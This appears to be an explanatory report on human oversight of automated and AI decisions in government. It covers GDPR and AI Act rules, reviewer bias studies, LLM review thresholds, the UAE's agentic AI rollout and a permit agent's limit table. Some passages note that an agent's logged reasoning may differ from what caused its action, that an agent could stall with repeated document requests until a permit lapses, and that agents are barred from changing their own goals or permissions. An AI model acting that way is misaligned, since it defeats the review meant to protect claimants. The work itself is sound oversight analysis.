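The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, rather than a human decision in each case or fixed rules. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation that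 uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

Of the five kinds of control, Article 14 requires monitoring and the ability to override. It requires approval only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions, for example in law enforcement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* therefore treats oversight under Article 14 as structurally different from the human involvement that lawyers usually read into Article 22. An agency that satisfies one article has not necessarily satisfied the other.

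Agencies do not yet have to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in such decisions.

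| Rule | Must a human decide each case? | What people must otherwise control | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless a contract, law or consent allows automation | Intervention and challenge on request | Applies |
| UK 2025 Act | No, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Intervention and challenge on request | Applies |
| Canada's directive | Yes, at Levels III and IV | Quality checks and overrides at lower levels | Applies, revised in June 2025 |
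| German administrative law | Yes, where there is discretion or no legal basis for automation | The rule itself | Applies |
| French Council's decision | No | Every change to the algorithm, and reconsideration on request | Applies |
| Finland's 2023 law | Only where a case needs individual consideration | The written rules, and reconsideration on request | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, except for remote biometric identification | Monitoring, overriding and stopping | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

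### An official who confirms every score

Suppose the official at the invented agency is free to disagree with the flags but confirms all 5,000, including the 4,000 false alarms. Under the EU guidelines, her review looks like a token gesture, and the agency would have to treat the decisions as solely automated.

Her record would be harder to judge if the model were much more accurate. If 4,950 of the 5,000 flagged claims contained errors, a careful official would also confirm nearly all of them. She should still have found some of the 50 false alarms, but a single week would include only about 100 flags and one false alarm, so confirming every flag that week would prove very little.

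The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system". This excludes an official who approves decisions without reading the files. It also seems to exclude one who reads every file and correctly agrees with the system, because her work doesn't improve the decisions. A fairer test is whether she would have decided differently if the file had been different. The agency could check this by adding files with known errors to her caseload, although how well real reviewers would do is a separate question.

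The result is different under Article 14 of the AI Act. Its design duties concern what the system lets the official do, and this system lets her reject every flag. The developer may therefore have complied even if she never rejects one, and the agency may still be breaching Article 22 of the GDPR. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes growing doubts about whether oversight is enough to control the risks, and a need for clearly assigned roles.

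### An official who must justify every departure

Another agency lets officials depart from the score only if they give written reasons. The official formally makes the decision, since she has the authority and can read the file, but disagreeing with the score takes longer than agreeing with it. If a Home Office caseworker has about 19 minutes for each red application and needs another 19 to write reasons, she completes one fewer application towards her daily target each time she departs from the score.

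Requiring officials to give reasons for overriding a score is reasonable in itself. An official who ignores scores because she dislikes a claimant's surname should have to explain herself. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft would also have departments document overrides so that they can find and correct faults in the system. But a department that records only overrides learns when officials distrust the system, not whether they had good reason to trust it in other cases.

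The simplest remedy is to require officials to give a short reason from the file, whether they follow the score or depart from it. To stop a payment, an official would have to identify the missing income or the incorrect rent, not just cite a high score. An official who cannot find such a reason was relying on the score to decide. The agency already owes the claimant a reason of this kind.

### Automatic grants and human refusals

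A third agency lets its system grant claims automatically and sends every possible refusal to an official. The invented agency could have done the same with its more accurate system. Arguing about whether the grants are human decisions seems pointless, because they plainly aren't and few claimants would object to being paid sooner.

Automated grants are still solely automated decisions with legal effects, so in the EU they need a legal basis. Canada's rule for Levels III and IV would forbid them, because it requires a person to make the final decision whether the claim is granted or refused. Finland's law is more lenient about grants. It normally allows automation only if the claimant has a right to have a person reconsider the decision, but this condition doesn't apply if the authority grants what she asked for and the claim doesn't concern another party.

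The refusals are harder to classify. The official knows that she sees only claims the system has already declined to grant. If 3,600 of 4,000 such claims fail the conditions, she will soon expect the next one to fail too. Her refusal is a human decision only if she has time to look for a reason to grant the claim and can grant it without a manager's permission.

A partial grant is also a partial refusal. A claimant who asks for €400 a month and receives €300 gets a letter headed "approved", but the system has refused her €100 a month without any official looking at her case. To keep its promise that people make the refusals, the agency has to send partial grants to an official as well. An official should also decide whether to demand repayment when the agency discovers that an automatic grant was a mistake, because having to repay two years of benefits can hurt a claimant more than an early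 refusal.

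## Whether human reviewers control predictive systems

Most rules on human involvement depend on officials being able to tell when a score is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, checked that assumption against the research. He grouped 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills, by what they require of people. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some let officials depart from the software's advice, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

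Reviewers may follow a score when other information should have made them doubt it (automation bias), or reject a score that they would have done better to follow (algorithm aversion). An official may make both errors if she follows the scores that confirm what she already thought of a claimant and rejects the rest, a pattern researchers call selective adherence.

### What reviewers do with advice

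Much of the evidence from real agencies dates from before 2022. The software is out of date, but the evidence still shows how officials behaved when they were free to disagree with a system. Green cites research finding that London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, in several places, American judges who received risk scores before making pretrial release decisions frequently overrode recommendations to release people, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

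Green counts the extra detentions as harm. A judge may sometimes have known something that the score left out, but that is a weaker explanation for the racial gap. He also mentions a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that screens reports of neglect and abuse.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This helps when the AI is wrong and the officer is right, but even a fair system may not change what a biased officer does.

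The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this last possibility in summer 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

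About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided without AI favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

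Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, but did not include an AI deciding alone. Since the generic AI strongly favoured men and participants followed it only part of the time, their involvement probably reduced its bias without removing it. That would be a modest success for human oversight, but far less than applicants would expect if they were promised that a person prevents discrimination.

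The participants were not public officials, and nobody's livelihood depended on their choices. But in follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them described concerns that would be familiar in many government offices. They said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

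Gaudeul and colleagues relate their work to earlier experiments on selective adherence by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The participants showed no automation bias, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the problem seems to lie in how people use advice in general, and an agency can't remove it by replacing the model with an experienced colleague.

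Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors the longer they use an AI tool. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that AI tools giving direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is a commentary and gives no sample sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect is real, an agency that tests reviewers only in their first week may overestimate how well they will catch errors later.

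### Which cases reach a reviewer

Even an excellent reviewer can correct only the cases she sees, and in many systems a score determines which cases those are. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much this selection can depend on small technical choices. In April 2026, Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, so she could check the model's answers against their labels.

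Yorke compared eight set-ups of the same model. The default included a description of each topic, a coding rule and six examples. Other set-ups left out the examples, added an instruction to reason before answering, specified the historical period or allowed free-text answers. An agency could reasonably have picked any of them. Their accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, with no statistically significant differences.

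But the set-ups made different mistakes. They gave differing labels to 291 (24.3%) of the 1,199 questions with complete results. In one of Yorke's examples, from 2006, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. Five set-ups filed the question under law and crime, as the human coders had done, and three under social welfare. Both answers are defensible, but a count of how often parliament discussed welfare would depend on which set-up was used.

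Yorke ran the default set-up five times, and pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. The alternative set-ups disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. It is uncertain how much of the extra disagreement comes from the set-ups themselves, because she ran the repeats about five months after the main experiment and the model may have changed by then.

Agreement among the set-ups did not guarantee a correct label. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, but the human coders had given a different one. Dropping every question on which the set-ups disagreed would have raised the default's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without improving any labels. An agency that reported only the higher figure would have hidden the cases that most needed human attention.

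Yorke then applied a simple review rule to all eight set-ups, sending any label with a score below 0.99 to a human. British government guidance describes routing uncertain outputs to reviewers in this general way. The rule flagged 36.0% of labels under the default, 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step, and as many as 41.0% under another set-up.

Yorke's figures imply that about 365 of the default's 1,200 labels disagreed with the human coders and that the rule flagged about 239 of those, so a flawless reviewer could have corrected roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. With step-by-step reasoning, about 378 labels disagreed, but the rule flagged only about 11 labels in total, so the same reviewer could have corrected at most 3% of the disagreements. In both cases, an agency could truthfully say that a person checks every output with a low score.

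Part of this contrast comes from how Yorke extracted the scores. When a model reasons before it answers, her procedure may pick up a score from the reasoning instead of the one for the final label, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models more confident. But an agency that used the same procedure would have the same problem, and might not notice because overall accuracy would look normal.

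Yorke tested no reviewers, so her experiment shows which errors could have reached a person but not how many that person would have caught. It also covers only one task and one family of models. Agencies should be more worried by the method than by the exact percentages, since few of them would think to compare eight set-ups before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

To find out whether official requirements would reveal such problems, Yorke analysed 37 documents, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Both the UK bodies and the EU institutions expect organisations to test AI, monitor it and have people review its outputs where the stakes are high, but they leave many choices about measures and pass marks to those organisations. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but the provisions Yorke cites do not specify how to measure agreement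 between repeated runs.

The British guidance is more specific but not binding. A guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times. A testing framework suggests, as an example, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The framework also recommends testing the triggers that hand a case to a person, and testing whether users without technical training can spot invented facts and bias, which comes closest to testing the reviewers themselves.

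The passages Yorke cites do not specifically address the effect of dropping disputed cases, and the UK documents rarely specify what should happen after a failed check. The UK's template for public transparency records lets agencies omit the specification of some off-the-shelf models, so outsiders may be unable to tell which version produced a result, let alone which set-up. Yorke studied the requirements, not what agencies do, so some agencies may test more thoroughly than the documents require.

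### Ten minutes or an hour per file

At the invented benefits agency, every flagged claim goes to an official, and how well she reviews it depends partly on how much time she has. The rates in this example are also invented, because none of these studies measured how many false alarms officials recognise in a given number of minutes.

If officials have 60 minutes per file, they clear 90% of the 4,000 false alarms, and the agency wrongly stops payments to the other 400 people. If they have 10 minutes, they clear only 30%, and 2,800 people wrongly lose their payments. This example assumes, for simplicity, that officials confirm all 1,000 real errors in either case.

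The careful review takes 5,000 hours a year and the quick one takes 833. The extra 4,167 hours protect 2,400 people, or about an hour and three-quarters of staff time per person. But a manager who measures the agency's success by the number of errors it finds will see no benefit, because both reviews find 1,000.

An agency with only 833 hours for review could flag 833 claims instead of 5,000 and give each a full hour.

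| Review | Hours | Errors found | People wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 files, 60 minutes each | 5,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 5,000 files, 10 minutes each | 833 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 833 files, 60 minutes each | 833 | about 167 | about 67 |

The last row assumes that a fifth of the flagged claims still contain an error, although the share should be higher among the highest scores. In that row, the agency misses 833 more errors than with the quick review and wrongly stops payments to about 2,733 fewer people. The quick review is better only if missing one error is worse than wrongly stopping about three people's payments. Few agencies would want to defend that judgement in public, but one with a savings target may act on it without saying so.

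The quick review spares 1,200 people compared with stopping all 5,000 payments automatically, so poor review can be better than none. Green worries that review also gives people "a false sense of security". If the agency would not have used this model without the promise of human review, the quick review helped cause 2,800 wrongful stops.

Some agencies may not have the staff even for a quick review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had good risk management and well-protected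 networks.

The remarks Will quotes from Rojas do not show that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about individuals, because Rojas works in IT security and gave no staffing figures in them. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. But the difficulty Rojas describes is real, since an agency that adopts AI because it has lost staff, or to cut staff, may no longer have the people whose review was supposed to make the system safe.

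### Who takes the blame

An official with ten minutes per file still signs every decision, so she is the obvious person to blame when one goes wrong. Elish (2019), whom Green cites, calls her position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may take the blame for something she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

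Green's main example is the first known arrest in the United States caused by a faulty facial recognition match, that of a Black man in Detroit whose match was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who used it. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined.

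Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief and the companies had introduced a technology known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An officer who knew that figure could fairly be blamed for relying on a match, but the people who kept the system in use should be held at least as accountable.

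Requirements for human oversight can make it easier for an agency to shift blame. The agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then blame the staff for not catching its mistakes. For example, Green found that Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

The invented agency's accountability table gives the official some protection, because it makes the director answerable for whom the model flags and the official answerable only for how she handled the file. It would protect her more if it also recorded how many minutes she had, because a tribunal that sees only her signature might reasonably assume she had time to read the evidence.

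### What no reviewer can repair

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer can check only the cases that the model was built to find. Suppose the invented agency trained its model to look for overpayments, because those cost it money. Even if officials judged every flagged file perfectly, they would never open the file of a claimant who receives €100 a month too little, because the model would not flag it. Careful review of individual files cannot correct this mistake, because the agency made it when it chose what to predict.

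Past checks can cause a similar problem. If the agency used to investigate mostly self-employed people, its records will mostly contain their errors, and the model will learn to flag similar cases. Officials will find real errors in the flagged files, so the model will seem to work. Retraining it on those results will strengthen the pattern.

What a model predicts can also change what the reviewer prioritizes. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. When they saw a risk score, they gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. A judge who is supposed to balance risk against the harm of imprisonment may therefore give risk more weight because the software measured only risk.

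Poland's profiling of unemployed people, which ran from 2014 to 2019, shows how little staff can do about a badly designed score. The German research institute HIIG describes a computer-based interview whose questions looked open but had fixed answers. For example, staff had to choose a person's main obstacle to finding work from a list of 22. The score placed each person in one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The first profile contained 2% of unemployed people, the second 65% and the third 33%.

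Poland's supreme audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The scoring rules assessed women differently from men. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change.

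The people closest to the system knew something was wrong, but a caseworker who disagreed with one person's profile could at best help that person. Changing the questions and scoring rules for everyone else required a decision by the government.

Green goes further and considers some tools unjust even when they are accurate, including police facial recognition. Better reviewers would make such tools harder to oppose, because the agency could point to its good quality control.

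### What might make review work

Giving reviewers more time is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets push people from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. This is plausible and fits the daily quotas at the British Home Office, but he gives no figures for how much extra time would help. More time alone is also unlikely to be enough, because a judge who uses her discretion in a biased way would not necessarily be fairer with another hour.

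In the studies Green reviewed, training reduced some aspects of automation bias, but the bias persisted even after people had been told to verify the system's output. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends combining training with clear guidance on overrides and data on reviewers' own performance and potential biases. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had asked for guidance and feedback, but the experiment did not test whether either would have changed their choices.

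Reviewers also need authority. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece, points out that a reviewer may formally meet the requirement for human review while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. But Green notes that most officials in high-stakes settings can already reject a score and often use that power badly. More authority helps only if the reviewer can tell good scores from bad ones.

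Explanations are supposed to reduce over-reliance, but the results have been disappointing. Some of the studies Green cites found that explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Spatola points to a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to be careful. An official can quickly check a note about missing payroll income, but not a list of 40 features and their weights.

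Asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion looks more promising. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with the algorithm. The invented agency would have to adapt the method, because an official who opens a flagged file already knows what the model suggested. It could mix in one unflagged file for every four flagged ones, without telling officials which are which. At an hour each, the extra 1,250 files would add a quarter to the workload. If the agency chose them at random, it could also expect to find about 13 errors the model had missed, and might learn what kinds of claims the model overlooks.

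Even with these measures, agencies still need to test whether review works in a particular office. Walter (2023) argues that they should use human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm in the case at hand. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022) in which participants failed to identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. This single experiment provides little evidence about experienced benefit officials, which is a reason to test them rather than assume they do better.

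Such a test need not take much staff time. Reviewing 100 old false alarms, hidden among normal files, would take the invented agency's officials 100 hours at the careful pace. Officials who would clear 30% of such files in the long run will usually clear between about 21 and 39 of the 100, so they are easy to distinguish from officials who clear 90%. The agency should also include some files with real errors, or officials could pass by clearing everyone. An outside auditor should choose the files and publish the results, since a bad score would embarrass the agency. The auditor should repeat the test after a few months, in case reviewers have become less alert.

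Green would make this kind of evidence a condition for using an algorithm. Under his proposal for institutional oversight, an agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show that the planned human review works. It would then have to publish this justification and obtain approval through a process open to the public. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved reliable, software could decide most cases, and too much human involvement might even make the results worse. In all other situations, people should mainly decide, and algorithms should be used only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

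This addresses a badly chosen prediction target better than more careful review does, because someone has to justify the target before the system affects anyone. Green does not abandon human oversight, and his evidence wouldn't justify abandoning it. Much of it shows that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases, which is a reason to find out when they do better.

His own proposal is less well tested than the policies he criticises. Members of the public may find it as hard to judge a technical justification as officials find it to judge a score, and an agency that wants a system has an incentive to make its justification persuasive. Outside scrutiny can work. Poland's audit office found serious faults in the profiling system, but by then job centres had already been using the scores to decide what help people could apply for.

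## Accountability when AI systems act on their own

An AI agent may make a series of judgments without producing a single decision that someone can review. The agent at the hypothetical benefits agency handles a claim in seven steps, ending with stopping the payment. Before that last step, it has already decided that a gap in the income record mattered, that the employer should supply payroll data and that the claimant's reply was not good enough. An official who approves only the last step sees an orderly file that supports stopping the payment.

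Small error rates also add up along the chain. If each of the seven steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 7% of claims contain at least one mistake. An auditor who samples single steps would still report 99% accuracy.

Some effects occur before any check takes place. For example, the employer learns from the request for payroll data that the agency is looking into the claimant, and an appeal cannot undo that disclosure.

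When an AI system acts on its own, many of the important choices move to whoever sets its goal, its permissions (which records and tools it may use) and its limits. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a person who sets the goal and the boundaries "rather than directing each step". An agent told to close cases within ten days may treat a late reply differently from one told to pay the correct amount, even if both use the same model.

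In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described an earlier version of this shift, in which discretion passed from front-line officials to the designers of rule-based software. They worried about who would check the designers and how agencies would treat people fairly in difficult cases. The designers' choices were at least written down as rules that people could find. An AI agent plans its own steps, so some of the discretion that an official used to have may now belong to no one.

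### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that AI models could now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". This describes what the technology can do and doesn't commit the government to removing officials from every service. But he also said that the government would judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they made the change.

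Official wording became more cautious over the year. In May, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) still referred to models "making decisions independently". The minister in charge of the project later said that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. By September the UAE Government (2026) was promising "human support when needed". In November the cabinet approved a strategy that aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of government work, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An office whose staff use an agent to look things up could meet the November wording, but could hardly meet the wording used in April.

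The UAE's national guide, issued in August, contains the most concrete safeguards for customers. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), an agent must get the customer's approval before taking any action. Exceptional cases go to an employee along with the details of the request, so the customer does not have to explain it again. Customers must also be able to object or make corrections.

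In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, explained how the government would supervise the agents. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he says that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that both people and AI systems audit it. His officials mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, while mistakes in the other 30% would be too risky. To reach half of all services, the government would have to convert about five in every seven of those it considers suitable.

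Al Olama also drew a "red line" at agents whose decisions would affect a person's livelihood. Yet work permits are among the first services planned for Mira, the government's personal AI assistant, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A foreign worker's livelihood depends on a work permit, so the plan would cross that line if Mira could refuse a permit itself, but not if it only prepared applications and an official decided every refusal.

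### What is in operation

*UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, states that some services already complete transactions while others are still in development. The table lists the federal agents and targets.

| System or target | Government | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TAMM AutoGov, which renews certain licences and medical appointments | Abu Dhabi | In operation |
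| Agent that renews trade licences | Ajman | First renewal completed in July |
| 16 of 21 electricity and water services | Dubai | Converted, according to the utility |
| Agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and IT support | Federal | Launched in May |
| Mira | Federal | Due in March 2027 |
| Agentic AI in half of sectors, services and operations | Federal | Target for 2028 |

The systems that complete transactions for the public belong mostly to individual emirates, while the 50% target and the control tower are federal. The first four federal agents seem to work mainly as assistants. For example, the customer service agent finds information for the employees who answer customers (The National, *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits*, 2026).

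Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. In Dubai, 13 of the 16 converted services rely on a framework for reconciling payments, which seems closer to bookkeeping than to handing over judgement. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform processes 95% of requests "using AI", but that could mean anything from sorting a request to deciding it. WAM reports numbers of services and transactions, but not of errors, refusals or appeals.

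It is also unclear what will count towards the federal target. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports that a self-assessment will help determine whether a system qualifies as agentic. Ministries judged on speed have a reason to assess themselves generously. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at Reem Finance, considers the target achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists. He thinks concerns about trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

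Other governments have begun to use agents. *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) mentions Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out services through a chat interface, and an assistant that Estonia is deploying. To judge any of these systems, outsiders would need to know how often it acted wrongly, how often a person noticed the error and how long correcting it took.

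Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the UAE's plan reckless soon after the announcement. They argue that an agent's mistake can hurt thousands of people before anybody notices, while a caseworker's hurts one. They expect the cause to be untraceable by the time the harm is visible, because each of an agent's steps builds on the last. They also warn that citizens will have to prove the system wrong, when the state should have to justify its actions.

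Their evidence comes from older systems, not from agents. They blame a self-learning system for the Dutch childcare scandal, although the harshest penalties came from a rule officials had chosen. The Dutch case still supports their point about the burden of proof, since parents had to fight demands that nobody had clearly explained. Their worry that causes will become untraceable is weaker if the control tower works as Al Olama describes, because a complete log would preserve the order of events. However, the reasoning an agent writes down may differ from what produced its action.

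### Whether authorisation is enough

Al Olama holds that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. He compares agents' permissions to those of bank employees, who have different levels of authority and check what others have prepared. On this view, accountability can rest on authorisation. Someone decides in advance what the agent may do, tests it, signs the limits and keeps records for an auditor. That person may have far more influence than an official who has ten minutes for each file.

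Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, provides much of the support for this view. He argues that many bad outcomes occur when a system works exactly as designed, so a reviewer who looks for malfunctions will find none. He describes an "oversight fallacy", in which governments attach accountability to visible results but do not examine the important design choices.

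Santoro imagines a city that buys a platform to coordinate traffic, energy, waste collection, policing and budgets, and later lets it set its own intermediate objectives. The platform sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, and the extra police record more incidents there. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. No single decision is clearly wrong. By the time residents complain to their elected officials, the priorities are already built into the system.

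He proposes setting guardrails before deployment that define what a system may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone and when people must review it. He also distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much fairness to give up for efficiency. An engineer can therefore sign off on a test result, but someone who answers to voters should decide that trade-off.

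Santoro is too pessimistic about review, though. He cites the child welfare tool in Allegheny County as an example of delegated authority, but staff there overrode many of its errors. His imaginary city also shows a problem with authorisation. Its officials authorised the update and could explain the goals they had set, but not how the platform later balanced them.

The opposing position holds that neither review nor authorisation means that a person made the individual decision. If a shop owner asks why the city refused her permit, the reviewer can say that the system recommended refusal, and the person who approved the design can say that the system stayed within its limits. Both answers may be true. Holding the institution responsible lets her sue it, but doesn't ensure that anyone there can defend the refusal.

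In Finland, a claimant can trace an automated decision back to a written rule and the officials who answer for it, which supporters of authorisation could cite in its favour. But an agent may choose its own order of steps, consult one register and ignore another, and do so differently for the claimant's neighbour. To provide the same accountability for an agent's decisions, authorisation must set limits narrow enough that the person who signed them could have predicted the outcome, at least where it harms somebody.

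### An agent that renews permits

A hypothetical city renews 20,000 shop permits a year. An owner qualifies if she has paid the fee, has a valid lease and faces no open fire-safety order. Gulf News' *Ajman launches UAE's first Agentic AI service to renew trade licences* describes a real AI agent that does similar work. When a trade licence depends on a lease that has to be renewed, the agent guides the customer through the lease renewal first.

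In Computer Weekly, Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research company IDC, advises governments to establish which decisions AI can make alone, which need human review and which people must lead. The hypothetical city applies the same idea to each action its agent might take.

| Action | What the agent may do | Who signs the limit | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the permit, lease, tax and fire-safety registers | Act freely | Heads of the departments that keep them | Each record consulted and what it contained |
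| Ask the owner for documents | Act freely, up to three times | Head of licensing | Requests and replies |
| Take the fee | Act after the owner approves | Finance director | Amount and approval |
| Renew a permit when every condition is met and the registers agree | Act freely | Head of licensing | Evidence for each condition and the version of the agent |
| Extend a permit for 60 days while a question is open | Act freely, once | Head of licensing | The open question and the official who received it |
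| Refuse a permit or let it lapse | Pass the case to an official, who decides | Head of licensing | The official's name, evidence and reason |
| Change a lease, tax or fire-safety record | Barred | Heads of the departments that keep them | Any attempt |
| Change its own goal or permissions | Barred | Chief executive | Any attempt |

The elected council would approve the policy behind the table, including the choice to let some doubtful shops trade for another 60 days. The signatures show who answers for each limit, and the log shows whether the agent kept to it. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for American state and local agencies, also treats ownership and an accessible audit trail as separate principles.

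Two people give approval in this table. The owner approves the payment, much as customers approve actions under the UAE's guide. Her approval protects her from paying for something she didn't want. It can't make a refusal her decision, because she is agreeing to a request on her own behalf, not deciding for the city.

Lapsed permits are listed alongside refusals because an agent could otherwise keep asking for more documents until the permit ran out. The owner would then lose her right to trade without a refusal that anyone could review. The city should prevent barred actions by withholding the access rights they require, such as those needed to change a lease record, rather than relying on instructions to the agent.

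Suppose 19,000 permits meet every condition and the other 1,000 go to officials, who spend half an hour on each. Officials would work 500 hours a year, compared with 10,000 if they handled every permit at the same pace. The city would keep most of the savings, and a person would decide every case in which an owner could lose her permit.

Automatic renewals can still do harm. If the fire department forgets to record an order, the agent will renew the permit of a dangerous shop, and the owner will have no reason to complain. The city would need to inspect a random sample of renewed shops to find such mistakes.

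### Two registers that disagree

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a widow whose pension stops because two databases conflict. Something similar could happen to a shop owner in the hypothetical city. Her permit expires on 30 April. The lease register shows that her lease of unit 12 ended on 31 March, while the property tax register lists her as the tenant of unit 12A until December. She is still in the same shop, which her landlord has renumbered.

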